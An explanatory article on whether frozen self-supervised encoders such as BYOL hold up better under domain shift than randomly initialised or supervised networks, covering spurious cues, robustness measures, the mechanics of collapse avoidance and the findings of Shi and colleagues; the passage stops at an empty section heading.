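# Frozen self-supervised features and random initialisation under domain shift

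## What is being compared

An image classifier learns from labelled examples and works best on images that resemble them. Its accuracy often drops when the images come from a new hospital or camera, or are drawn in a new style. Researchers call this difference between the training data and the data a model is used on a domain shift. One proposed remedy has two stages. First, an encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features, learns from unlabelled images. Its weights are then frozen, and only a small classifier on top is trained on the labelled images. The usual alternative is to start with random weights and train the whole network on the labelled images. Which approach works better under domain shift depends on the networks compared, the kind of shift, and how performance is measured.

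### Cows on beaches and drawings of cows

A classifier that has to tell cows from camels might be trained on photographs in which nearly all the cows stand on grass and nearly all the camels on sand. The example goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which showed that a commercial image-tagging service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For cows on a beach, the service's top five labels included water and seashore but not cow. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) added the camels and explained that a network can reduce its training error with a simple rule, green ground for cows and beige ground for camels, which fails for cows on a beach.

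The training photographs are the source domain, which supplies the training labels. Photographs of cows on beaches and drawings of cows are two target domains, which are different data used to test the model. The shape of the animal is a core feature because it determines the label in every domain. The colour of the ground is a spurious cue because it predicts the label in the source domain but not in the target domains. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest collecting data in several places to tell the two apart. If 80% of cows stand in green pastures in one country and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass varies, while the shape of a cow stays the same.

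The classifier fails on beaches and drawings for different reasons. Nothing in the beach picture is new, since the source had many cows, plenty of sand and even a few cows on sand, but sand no longer predicts camels. A drawing may show no ground that could mislead the classifier, but pen strokes on white paper look like nothing in the source, so training never determined how the network should respond to them. If the source had no cows on sand, that combination would also be new, and the beach test would mix both kinds of failure.

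*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives each kind of shift a name and a formula. Let z be a feature that does not determine the label, with distribution p in the source and q in the target.

- Diversity shift is half the total of |p(z) − q(z)| over the values of z that occur in only one of the two domains. Pen strokes count here.
- Correlation shift covers the values that occur in both. For each value, take the differences |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, add them up over the labels y, and multiply by √(p(z)q(z)), so that rare values count for little. Half the total over all such values is the correlation shift. Sand counts here, because the chance of "camel" given sand is high in the source and low on the beach.

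Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The distinction is still in use: *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) divides shifts in the same way.

The drop is large in practice. In 2018, Beery and colleagues took a network pre-trained on the photograph collection ImageNet and trained it to recognise animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. It got 19% of images wrong at camera locations it had trained on and 41% wrong at new ones. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a benchmark of night-time camera pictures from Japan, still treats the loss of accuracy at unseen locations as a central challenge.

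### The networks

The encoder turns an image x into features g(x), and the head is the small classifier that turns those features into a predicted label. The head is usually linear: it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, giving a score v·g(x), where v is the list of weights. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) use this notation in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* for the two standard ways to reuse a pre-trained encoder. Linear probing freezes the encoder and uses the source labels to train only v. Fine-tuning uses them to train v and to continue training g.

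Self-supervised learning is one way to train the encoder, using unlabelled data and a task made from the data themselves. BYOL, the method that recurs most below, trains an encoder to produce matching features for two altered copies of the same image. *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* (2026) tests both ways of reusing an encoder. A BYOL encoder is first trained on images of radio galaxies. One test fits a single layer on the frozen encoder to separate two types of galaxy, and the other unfreezes the encoder and trains the whole network.

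Freezing the encoder does not by itself stop a classifier from using grass to identify the animal. A BYOL encoder may capture the animal's shape and the ground's colour equally well, and training the head on the source photographs does little to favour shape.

The phrase "randomly initialised network" has two meanings, and papers do not always specify which one applies. In the first, the encoder keeps its random starting weights and only the head learns. The encoder's outputs are called random features, and the encoder itself has learned nothing from any image. In the second, called training from scratch, the whole network starts from random weights and learns from the source labels. This network learns only from the cow and camel photographs, and what it learns may well include the colour of the ground.

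Beating random features is therefore little evidence of beating a network trained from scratch, and vice versa. Suppose, with invented numbers, that random features reach 55% accuracy on the beach pictures, frozen BYOL features 70%, and a network trained from scratch 80%. Both baselines could be called "a randomly initialised network", yet BYOL beats the first by 15 points and loses to the second by 10. A from-scratch network that relied wholly on the grass rule might instead do worse on the beach pictures than random features, in which case beating it there would not be much of an achievement.

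Fine-tuning and training from scratch minimise the same training loss and differ only in their starting weights, as Kumar and colleagues point out, so a gap between them is the effect of those weights. A gap between a frozen encoder and a network trained from scratch has two possible causes, the pre-training and the freezing, which can't be separated without a third network in the comparison.

The other common baseline is an encoder pre-trained with labels, most often those of ImageNet. In much of the robustness literature, "pre-trained" simply means an encoder of this kind. Comparing a self-supervised encoder with one of these tests whether leaving out the labels helps, not whether pre-training helps. The comparison also depends on where the labels come from. In *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) trained a supervised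 encoder on the source images and their labels, and a BYOL encoder on the same images without labels, then froze both. An ImageNet encoder has instead been trained on different images, with labels made for a different task.

| Network | Data for pre-training the encoder | Labels in pre-training | What the source labels train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen self-supervised encoder | Unlabelled images | None | Head |
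| Fine-tuned self-supervised encoder | Unlabelled images | None | Encoder and head |
| Random features | None | None | Head |
| Training from scratch | None | None | Encoder and head |
| Frozen label-trained encoder | Labelled images, often ImageNet | Those of the pre-training images | Head |
| Fine-tuned label-trained encoder | Labelled images, often ImageNet | Those of the pre-training images | Encoder and head |

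Every row uses a source-trained head, meaning one that learns from source labels. Some studies instead use a target-trained head, which is fitted on a little labelled target data. For the cow classifier, that data would be a handful of labelled beach pictures, and the score would measure performance on an easier task.

### The measures

Target accuracy is the share of target images that the classifier labels correctly. It is the simplest measure, but an average can hide complete failure on a small group of images. If 95 of 100 test images show the animal on its usual ground, the grass rule scores 95% while getting the other five wrong.

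Worst-group accuracy reveals this. It is the model's lowest accuracy on any group of test pictures that share a label and a cue (cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass, camels on sand). The grass rule's worst-group accuracy is zero. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this problem, with birds on matching and mismatching backgrounds. A standard image network, fine-tuned on it in the usual way, reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. Labelling errors may explain some of that gap, since *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that three species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds. The weakness also appears in newer models on other images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested large vision-language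 models, which answer questions about pictures, on images chosen for their spurious cues, and the best model scored 37.9%.

A second defect of target accuracy is that classifiers with higher source accuracy tend to have higher target accuracy too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed effective robustness to correct for this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They plotted target accuracy against source accuracy for many ImageNet models, after converting each accuracy a to ln(a/(1 − a)), and the ordinary models fell close to a straight line. Effective robustness is a model's target accuracy minus the target accuracy the line predicts from its source accuracy. To measure what pre-training adds, one fits the line to models trained from scratch.

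For example, *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) fitted a line to ordinary ImageNet models, with average accuracy over several shifted test sets as the target, and obtained a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49. A model with 80% source accuracy converts to ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The line then gives 0.76 × 1.39 − 1.49 = −0.44, which converts back to a predicted target accuracy of 39%. If the model actually reaches 50%, its effective robustness is 11 points. Suppose a second model has 90% source accuracy and reaches the 54% target accuracy that the line predicts. Its effective robustness is zero, but it labels more target images correctly than the first model, so it would be the better one to deploy. Because a method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy in both domains, Taori and colleagues also report how much a method changes target accuracy.

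The measure requires source and target accuracy to fall along a line, and sometimes they don't. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found an almost perfect linear fit across 162 models on FMoW, a satellite-image dataset. But on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from 50% (chance level) to 95% at a new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data together with irrelevant features can make the line slope downwards, so that models with higher source accuracy do worse on the target.

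Pre-training also complicates the comparison, because a pre-trained model has seen data that the source test set does not represent. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The shifted test set was a re-collected version of CIFAR-10. When the baseline used only CIFAR-10 accuracy, the ImageNet networks appeared 3.9 points more robust than predicted. Adding ImageNet accuracy to the baseline reduced this advantage to 0.6 points. The 2022 study of unsupervised encoders by Shi and colleagues uses "effective robustness" differently, to mean the plain drop in accuracy from source to target, so a smaller number is better.

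### The benchmarks and the four views

Three of the six datasets that recur test changes of style. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives their sizes. PACS has 9,991 images of seven classes, as photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. OfficeHome has 15,588 images of 65 classes, as art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. DomainNet has 586,575 images of 345 classes in six styles. The usual test trains a model on all the styles but one and tests it on the one left out.

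Waterbirds tests whether a classifier relies on the background, as it would if it failed to recognise a cow on a beach. The dataset combines photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds. According to *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

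The remaining two come from WILDS, a collection of shifts that occur in real applications. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added unlabelled data to the collection. Camelyon17 involves detecting tumour in small patches of tissue from a hospital absent from the training data. FMoW involves classifying land use in satellite images taken years after the training images, and its score is that of the worst-performing region of the world. Ye and colleagues estimate that diversity shift dominates in PACS, OfficeHome and Camelyon17, so a method could do well on all three and still be misled by a background such as sand.

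Researchers hold four competing views on what pre-training contributes, based on evidence from different networks. Shi and colleagues argue from frozen encoders that features learned without labels are more robust, and *Scaling Channel-Adaptive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) draws the same conclusion for microscope images. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, argue from fine-tuned networks that pre-training helps with inputs the source could not have produced ("out-of-support" inputs, such as the drawings) but does not correct reliance on a misleading cue. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, fine-tuned ImageNet networks on Waterbirds and found that pre-training changes which misleading cues a classifier uses, suppressing some and amplifying others. Yu and colleagues, working mainly with label-trained ImageNet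 encoders, hold that much of the apparent gain on standard benchmarks comes from test images that resemble the pre-training data.

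## How BYOL-style training works, and what an untrained network already provides

How much a frozen encoder can help under domain shift depends on which information its training led it to keep from each image. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) introduced BYOL in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* and used it to train on ImageNet without the labels.

### One training step

BYOL-style training uses two networks. The online network, with weights θ, learns by gradient descent to predict the outputs of the target network, which has weights ξ.

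1. Make two altered copies of an image, called views, v and v′. Each is a random crop, enlarged to a standard size and sometimes mirrored, with random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Some views also lose their colour, get blurred or have their brightest pixels inverted. These alterations are the augmentations.
2. Pass v through the online network. Its encoder produces 2,048 features, a small network called the projector reduces them to 256 numbers, z, and another small network, the predictor, turns z into a prediction q(z).
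3. Pass v′ through the target network, which has its own encoder and projector but no predictor. Call its output z′.
4. Scale both vectors to length 1 and take the squared distance between them: L = ‖q(z)/‖q(z)‖ − z′/‖z′‖‖² = 2 − 2cos(q(z), z′). The loss is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 4 if they point in opposite directions.
5. Swap the two views, compute the loss again and add the two values.
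6. Change θ by a gradient step that lowers the total, treating the target's outputs as constants. This is the stopped gradient: the loss never changes ξ directly.
7. Move the target network a little toward the online one: ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ. With τ = 0.996 at the start of training, it covers 0.4% of the distance per step. By the end τ has risen to 1 and the target stands still.

After training, Grill and colleagues kept only the online encoder. A linear probe on this encoder, a standard 50-layer network, reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.5% to 78.9% for the same architecture trained with labels.

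In a toy example of one update, using one half of the loss, the encoder and projector together multiply a view's brightness by each of two weights, and the predictor passes its input through unchanged. The online weights are (0.6, 0.8) and the target weights are (1, 0). View v has brightness 1, so the prediction is (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1. View v′ has brightness 2, so the target output is (2, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to length 1. The loss is (0.6 − 1)² + (0.8 − 0)² = 0.80. Its gradient with respect to the online weights is (−1.28, 0.96), and a step of size 0.1 against the gradient changes them to (0.728, 0.704). The loss on the same two views drops to 0.56. The target weights then become 0.996 × (1, 0) + 0.004 × (0.728, 0.704) = (0.9989, 0.0028).

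A network this small can't learn anything about images, because its scaled output is the same at every brightness. Large networks can also end up producing the same output for every image.

### Why the output does not become constant

If the network produces the same output for every image, which researchers call collapse, each view predicts the other perfectly and the loss is zero. The features then carry no information, and a linear head on ImageNet's 1,000 classes scores at the chance level of 0.1%.

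Collapse to a constant output happens easily. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) introduced SimSiam, a version of BYOL without the moving average. Both views go through the same encoder, and the gradient still stops on one side. A linear probe on ImageNet reached 67.7% accuracy. When Chen and He let the gradient flow through both sides and changed nothing else, the loss fell to its minimum almost at once, the outputs became constant and accuracy dropped to 0.1%.

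So the loss allows collapse, and whatever prevents it must lie in how training moves the weights. Grill and colleagues offered an explanation that starts from a perfect predictor. Leaving out the scaling to length 1, the best prediction from z is the average target output among all views that share that z, and the remaining error is the variance around this average:

E‖q*(z) − z′‖² = E[Σᵢ Var(z′ᵢ | z)]

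Discarding information from z can't reduce this variance. Suppose the target output is +1 for half the images and −1 for the other half. The error is 0 if z differs between the two halves, but 1 if z is constant, because the best prediction is then 0. The online network therefore can't reduce the error by becoming constant. The target network could, but the loss never changes its weights, which only follow the online network's weights.

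This explanation requires the predictor to stay near-optimal, and the 2020 experiments fit that. After 300 passes through ImageNet, BYOL reached 72.5% accuracy, but only 0.2% without the predictor and 0.3% without the target network. Copying the online weights into the target at every step, instead of averaging them, gave 5.5%, but setting the predictor's learning rate to ten times that of the rest of the network raised this to 66.6%. The moving average seems to help mainly by giving the predictor time to keep up. A later review, *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), also concludes that the average isn't needed to avoid collapse, though it can produce better features.

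Proofs exist mostly for linear networks. Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, showed under simplifying assumptions that the encoder's weights shrink to zero without the stopped gradient. With it, training can settle at either zero or useful weights, depending on the starting weights and the weight decay (a steady pull of all weights toward zero). Richemond, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *The Edge of Orthogonality*, tracked a linear predictor during training on ImageNet and found that it passed a growing number of independent directions, whereas collapse would reduce that number.

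Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) dropped several of Tian and colleagues' assumptions in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*. They also proved the BYOL paper's conjecture that BYOL's updates don't, in general, minimise any well-defined function. In the linear case, minimising the original loss directly always ends in collapse, whereas the useful resting points of BYOL's updates are generally stable, so training that starts near one stays there. No one has yet proved that training gets near one. The moving-average version reached a useful resting point in 92.8% of 10,000 simulations with single-number inputs and went to zero in the rest.

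### The dispute over batch normalisation

For a time in 2020, BYOL seemed to avoid collapse because of an implementation detail, batch normalisation. This common layer rescales each number inside a network by its mean and spread over the current batch of images, so one image's output depends partly on the others. Researchers reproducing BYOL had left the layer out of the projector and predictor, and their network learned nothing.

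*Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)*, a blog post from the AI company Imbue, compares training with and without batch normalisation after ten passes through STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A linear probe scored 57.7% with batch normalisation and 28.3% without it, about the same as the 28.8% for an encoder with random weights. Without batch normalisation, outputs for different images were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9999. Imbue concluded that batch normalisation introduces a hidden comparison between images, because it spreads out the outputs in a batch so that they can't all coincide.

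*BYOL works even without batch statistics* (Richemond, Grill and colleagues, 2020) confirmed that removing every batch normalisation layer makes BYOL fail, cutting ImageNet accuracy from 74.3% to 0.1%. But BYOL reached 65.7% without those layers when the starting weights were rescaled to compensate. It reached 73.9% when batch normalisation was replaced by rescaling both the activations within each image and the weights. Neither version lets one image affect another's output, so a hidden comparison between images can't be what prevents collapse. Chen and He's experiment supports this, since both of their runs used the same batch normalisation and one still collapsed.

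In Imbue's follow-up runs, reported in its *Appendix for "Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning"*, a network without any batch normalisation recovered from collapse at a learning rate of 0.2 but stayed collapsed at 0.1. Batch normalisation therefore plays a real but smaller role by keeping the numbers inside the network well scaled, which makes training more reliable.

### Methods that prevent collapse in other ways

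SimCLR explicitly compares images, using a loss that pulls two views of the same image together and pushes views of different images, called negative examples, apart. A network that gives every image the same output can't push different images apart, so it no longer minimises the loss. However, SimCLR needs many negative examples at once. When Grill and colleagues cut the batch from 4,096 images to 256, SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.9% to 64.3%, while BYOL's fell only from 72.5% to 71.8%. MoCo can use small batches because it stores features from earlier images and uses them as negatives. It computes these features with a slow-moving average of the encoder, an idea that BYOL adopted for a different purpose.

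Barlow Twins trains without negatives, a predictor or a second network. It measures the correlation Cᵢⱼ, over a batch, between feature i of one view and feature j of the other, and minimises Σᵢ(1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λΣᵢ≠ⱼCᵢⱼ². The first term makes each feature agree across the two views, the second stops features from duplicating one another, and λ sets the balance between the terms. A constant feature can't satisfy the first term because it has no correlation with anything.

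The DINO family is now the usual choice. *Converge to Surprise* (2026) groups DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3 with BYOL because each trains a student network to match a teacher that is a moving average of the student. In DINO, both networks output a fixed number of values that add up to 1, and the student's values for one view must match the teacher's for another. Training can collapse so that every image goes to the same output or spreads evenly over all of them. *dIon* (2026), which adapts the method to mass spectra, explains that DINOv2 prevents this by balancing each batch across the outputs and sharpening the teacher's values so that they can't flatten out. *dIon* adds that avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee useful features.

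### Learning from a random network

A much simpler way to avoid collapse is to keep the target network fixed at its random starting weights. Its output for each image then stays the same during training but differs between images, so a constant prediction has a large error. Grill and colleagues tried this before settling on the moving average. On ImageNet, a linear probe reached 1.4% accuracy on the random network and 18.8% on an encoder trained to predict that network's outputs.

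The online network learns from having to predict the target's output for v′ from v alone, even though the target's random weights contain no information about images that it could copy. It can succeed only to the extent that the output depends on something both views share, such as the animal in the picture, so it learns to extract such things.

This result was the core motivation for BYOL. If training a network to predict a poor network's outputs produces a better network, the better one can serve as the next target, and the process can repeat. The moving average turns these rounds into a continuous process, and with the same amount of training it raised accuracy from 18.8% to 72.5%.

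### What random features contain

An accuracy of 1.4% is very low but still fourteen times chance, because the features from an encoder with random weights still depend on the image. In a convolutional network, the first layer slides small random filters over the image, and each filter responds more strongly to some colours and patterns than to others. Later layers mix these responses at random and average them over the image. The resulting summary is arbitrary, but the encoder computes it the same way for every image, and images that look alike tend to get similar summaries. The head can then use any combination of features that correlates with the label.

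For example, a photograph could be described by its greenness and brightness, with invented values of (0.8, 0.4) for a cow on grass and (0.3, 0.7) for a camel on sand. A random feature with weights 1 and −0.5 gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the cow and 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05 for the camel. A head that predicts "cow" when this feature exceeds 0.3 classifies both correctly, but it has learned to associate grass with cows, using a feature from an untrained encoder.

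The performance of random features varies greatly with the task. In *How Does the Downstream Accuracy of Barlow Twins Scale with Pre-training Set Size?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Olerinskiy (2026) trained a small vision transformer with Barlow Twins on between 1,000 and 100,000 unlabelled photographs, then froze it and fitted a linear head for each of 19 tasks, using 1,000 labelled images per task. The baseline used the same heads on a randomly initialised encoder.

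| Tasks | Random encoder | Barlow Twins, 1,000 images | Barlow Twins, 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs (7) | 9.5% | 21.5% | 31.9% |
| Medical and satellite images (4) | 57.0% | 67.9% | 71.2% |
| Counting and geometry (8) | 21.3% | 27.2% | 29.6% |
| All 19 | 24.4% | 33.7% | 39.2% |

On the medical and satellite tasks, an untrained encoder already reached 57%, so a frozen encoder's score of 70% there would be less impressive than it looks on its own. Pre-training on photographs still added 14.2 points on these tasks, 10.9 of them from the first 1,000 images. The absolute figures are somewhat optimistic because Olerinskiy reports each head's best test score during its training, but he treated the random encoder the same way.

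All of these experiments measure whether features are useful, but not whether they are robust to domain shift, because the head is trained and tested on different images from the same dataset. A frozen encoder whose features mostly record grass could score far above the random baseline and still lose all of that advantage on images with beach backgrounds.

In its tests on other datasets, the BYOL paper reports a separate baseline called "Random init", which is a network trained from scratch. On Food-101, a set of food pictures, training from scratch reached 86.9% and a linear probe on frozen BYOL features reached 75.3%. On Caltech-101, a much smaller set of pictures of everyday objects, the linear probe did better, with 94.2% against 72.6% for training from scratch.

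### What the augmentations decide

The online network can predict only what v reveals about v′. If the augmentations randomly change the hue of each view, the hue of v doesn't help predict the hue of v′. Any part of the target's output that depends on hue then adds error that no predictor can remove, so training weakens that part. A cow's head keeps its shape when the hue changes, so the online network can predict features that depend on shape. In general, training pushes the encoder to ignore whatever the augmentations change and allows it to keep the rest.

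Tian and colleagues' linear model quantifies this push. Suppose the data have a variance of 1 in every direction and the augmentations add random variation with variance σ². Without weight decay, and once the target has caught up with the online network, the useful equilibrium for the predictor's strength in each direction is 1/(1 + σ²). That strength is 0.8 under mild augmentation (σ² = 0.25) and 0.2 under strong augmentation (σ² = 4). A little weight decay makes the encoder's features shrink along with the predictor. If weight decay exceeds 1/(4(1 + σ²)), collapse is the only stable outcome. Stronger augmentation lowers this threshold, which makes collapse more likely.

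This model disturbs all directions equally, whereas real augmentations affect colour far more than shape. *Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) lets the directions differ in its analysis of a close relative of BYOL, which predicts the features of a whole input from a partly masked one. Near the collapsed state, each direction has its own μ, the ratio of the force that makes it grow to the force that makes it shrink. The direction grows if μ is above 1 and dies out if μ is below 1. This ratio depends partly on how much of the direction carries over from one view to the other. An encoder may therefore collapse only partially, losing the directions that the views don't share and keeping the rest.

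An encoder won't necessarily keep all the information that its training task allows it to keep. Two crops of the same photograph have much the same mix of colours, and different photographs usually have different mixes. If cropping is the only augmentation, SimCLR can mostly solve its task by matching colours, so training does little to make it learn shapes. Grill and colleagues found in 2020 that removing the colour changes from the augmentations lowered ImageNet accuracy by 22.2 points for SimCLR and 9.1 for BYOL. They attribute BYOL's smaller drop to its task, which trains the online network to predict anything the target captures, even when colour alone would be enough to tell the images apart.

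BYOL's loss also acts on the encoder only indirectly. The encoder's output passes through two small networks, a projector and a predictor, before BYOL computes the loss, so the frozen features may keep some of the information that the loss discourages.

Whether it helps to ignore something depends on the task. *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) notes that ignoring differences in style can help a model generalise and can block shortcuts such as colour matching. If slides from a new hospital differed from the old ones only in tint, an encoder that ignored tint would produce nearly the same features for both, and the old head would still work. But as Olerinskiy points out, an encoder that ignores colour can't tell a red car from a yellow one.

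The standard augmentations cover only some of the differences between domains. They change the colour of the grass under a cow but leave the grass texture in place, so a BYOL encoder can retain that spurious cue. No combination of cropping, recolouring and blurring turns a photograph of a cow into a pen drawing, so training does not directly push the encoder to produce similar features for both images.

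## The view that label-free features are more robust because they keep more of the input

BYOL's augmentations preserve an animal's shape in both views of a photograph, so a BYOL encoder can learn to record shape even when it isn't needed to predict the source labels. Shi and colleagues expect this to make label-free features more robust than supervised ones. Their 2022 study partly supports this. Under the most extreme shifts, the self-supervised encoders kept information that supervised training lost, but the usual kind of head, trained on source labels, mostly failed to use it.

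### The argument

Suppose every cow in the source photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A supervised network can then classify every training image correctly from the background alone, so it may never learn the animals' shapes, since doing so would not reduce its errors. Shi and colleagues call the supervised objective target-driven because it rewards features only for predicting the label.

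Shi and colleagues call label-free objectives input-driven because these objectives favour features that represent the image itself. The clearest case is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into features and then rebuilds the image from them. If the features leave out the animal's shape, the rebuilt image is wrong. BYOL doesn't rebuild the image, but its task still favours features that record what the two views share. Shi and colleagues expect label-free training to increase mutual information, which measures how much the features reveal about the input. If an encoder keeps both shape and ground colour, the head determines which of them is used.

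The claim about supervised training has good support. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks on data in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied only on the simplest feature, even when the data contained 249 more complex ones that they were able to learn. Scrambling all the complex features left performance intact, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance.

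Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add that whether supervised learning favours a shortcut depends on how good the shortcut is and how much data there is. They treat supervised learning as compression, where the best rule minimises the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to describe the labels given the rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grass rule takes 10 bits to describe and gets 5% of images wrong, while the shape rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the grass rule's labels takes about 0.29 bits per image, so the shape rule gives the shorter total description after roughly 3,500 images. If every cow stands on grass, the grass rule makes no mistakes and gives the shorter description however much data there is. In experiments on partly synthetic data, neural networks moved from feature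 to feature in the order this theory predicts. More data isn't always better, because it can also favour a rule that uses a complex but unreliable cue.

The claim about label-free training is less secure. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) describes simplicity bias as a tendency to learn the simplest features that satisfy the training objective, whether or not it uses labels. BYOL's objective requires the encoder to keep only enough of the image to predict one view from another.

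### How the study measures robustness

Shi and colleagues compared eight ways of training an encoder: BYOL, SimCLR, SimSiam, four kinds of autoencoder, and supervised training. Within each experiment, all the encoders learned from the same source images, so the self-supervised ones did not benefit from a larger or more varied training set. The supervised encoder also received the augmentations standard in self-supervised learning.

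After training, the researchers froze each encoder and fitted both a source-trained and a target-trained head on it. This gives three accuracies:

- A: source images, source-trained head
- B: target images, source-trained head
- C: target images, target-trained head

The paper reports C together with two differences. Head bias is b = C − B, the accuracy on target images that a target-trained head recovers. Shift sensitivity is s = A − C, the loss that remains after the change of head. They add up to the ordinary drop in accuracy from source to target:

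s + b = (A − C) + (C − B) = A − B

The split is meant to separate the encoder's failures from the head's. If the encoder has lost the animal's shape, no new head can recover it, so b is small and s is large. b is large when the encoder has kept the shape but the source-trained head relies on grass.

Because A and C come from different heads, shift sensitivity compares two different classifiers. It can also be low because the encoder is poor. An encoder that captures nothing useful scores at chance in both domains, so its shift sensitivity is zero.

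### What the encoders kept

The most extreme test uses MNIST-CIFAR, a dataset from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Each image joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10. In the source domain, a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with an aeroplane, while in the target domain the pairing is random. The digits are much easier to recognise than the vehicles, so a supervised network can get every source label right from the digit alone.

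Target-trained heads classified the digit with at least 97.7% accuracy on features from all eight encoders. The supervised encoder's features kept almost nothing about the vehicle that a linear head could use, since a target-trained head reached only 51.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Target-trained heads identified the vehicle with 84.8% accuracy on BYOL features, 85.8% on SimCLR, 87.8% on SimSiam, and an average of 79.9% on the autoencoders.

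Shi and colleagues augmented the digit and the photograph separately before joining them, so every view contained part of each. This may have helped the self-supervised encoders, because a random crop of the whole image could have cut out most of the photograph.

CdSprites, the second synthetic dataset, contains images of simple shapes. Each shape has its own colour in the source (purple ovals, cyan hearts, white squares), while colours are random in the target. Shi and colleagues left out the usual colour changes here because one of the tasks was to recognise colour. With target-trained heads, shape accuracy was 91.1% for BYOL, 69.2% for SimSiam and 44.0% for the supervised network, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The result therefore varies a good deal between self-supervised methods.

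This advantage appeared only when shape and colour were perfectly correlated. At correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, target-trained heads identified the shapes perfectly on both supervised and self-supervised encoders. That fits the compression account, in which even a few exceptions can make the harder feature worth learning. The need for a perfect correlation also limits how widely the result applies, because real shortcuts usually have exceptions. In Waterbirds, for example, 5% of the training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water.

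The autoencoder results don't fit this view well. Autoencoders have to rebuild the whole image, which makes them the most input-driven of the methods, so on this view they should have done best. They came second to the self-supervised encoders on MNIST-CIFAR, and on CdSprites they identified about half of the shapes whether or not colour predicted shape in the source. Shi and colleagues suggest that autoencoders waste capacity on fine detail. Keeping more of the input also isn't enough by itself, because the information has to be in a form the head can use, and a linear head can't untangle everything that a decoder can.

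### Tissue slides and satellite images

The gaps shrank or reversed on real shifts. On Camelyon17, where the test tissue slides come from an unseen hospital, heads trained on 10% of the target test data scored 89.9% on BYOL features and 86.8% on supervised ones, with standard deviations of one to two points. On FMoW, where satellite-image classifiers are scored on their worst region, the supervised encoder led 35.6% to 31.3% with heads trained on the same share of target test data.

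Shi and colleagues nonetheless count FMoW in favour of label-free training, because BYOL's shift sensitivity was 12.1 points and the supervised network's was 37.7. Adding s to C gives source accuracies of 43.4% for BYOL and 73.3% for the supervised network. BYOL's accuracy fell less because it started lower. A small drop does make performance easier to predict before deployment, the benefit Shi and colleagues stress, but the supervised network was more accurate in both domains.

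They also built versions of the two datasets with an adjustable spurious cue. At a correlation of 1, Camelyon17's training set contains only benign tissue from two hospitals and only malignant tissue from the third, so anything that identifies the hospital also predicts the label. In FMoW, each land-use class comes from a single region. For example, all wind farms are from Asia and all solar farms are from Europe. To lower the correlation, they mix in images that break the pattern while keeping the training set the same size.

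Supervised training lost its lead on FMoW as the cue became stronger. With a correlation of 1 and heads trained on the target domain, BYOL reached 27.4% and the supervised network 25.7%. On Camelyon17, the three self-supervised encoders averaged 80.9%, compared with 73.4% for supervised training, although BYOL scored only 74.8%.

An abstract for an earlier workshop version, *How robust are pre-trained models to distribution shift?*, described self-supervised models as consistently more robust than both alternatives. In the version published at ICLR, Shi and colleagues still claim that features learned without labels generalise better under both extreme and realistic shifts. They conclude more specifically that unsupervised methods consistently beat supervised training when the shift is extreme, and that self-supervised methods have comparable or better target accuracy in every experiment.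 The FMoW result, 31.3% against 35.6%, is a large gap to call "comparable".

### The same encoders with an ordinary head

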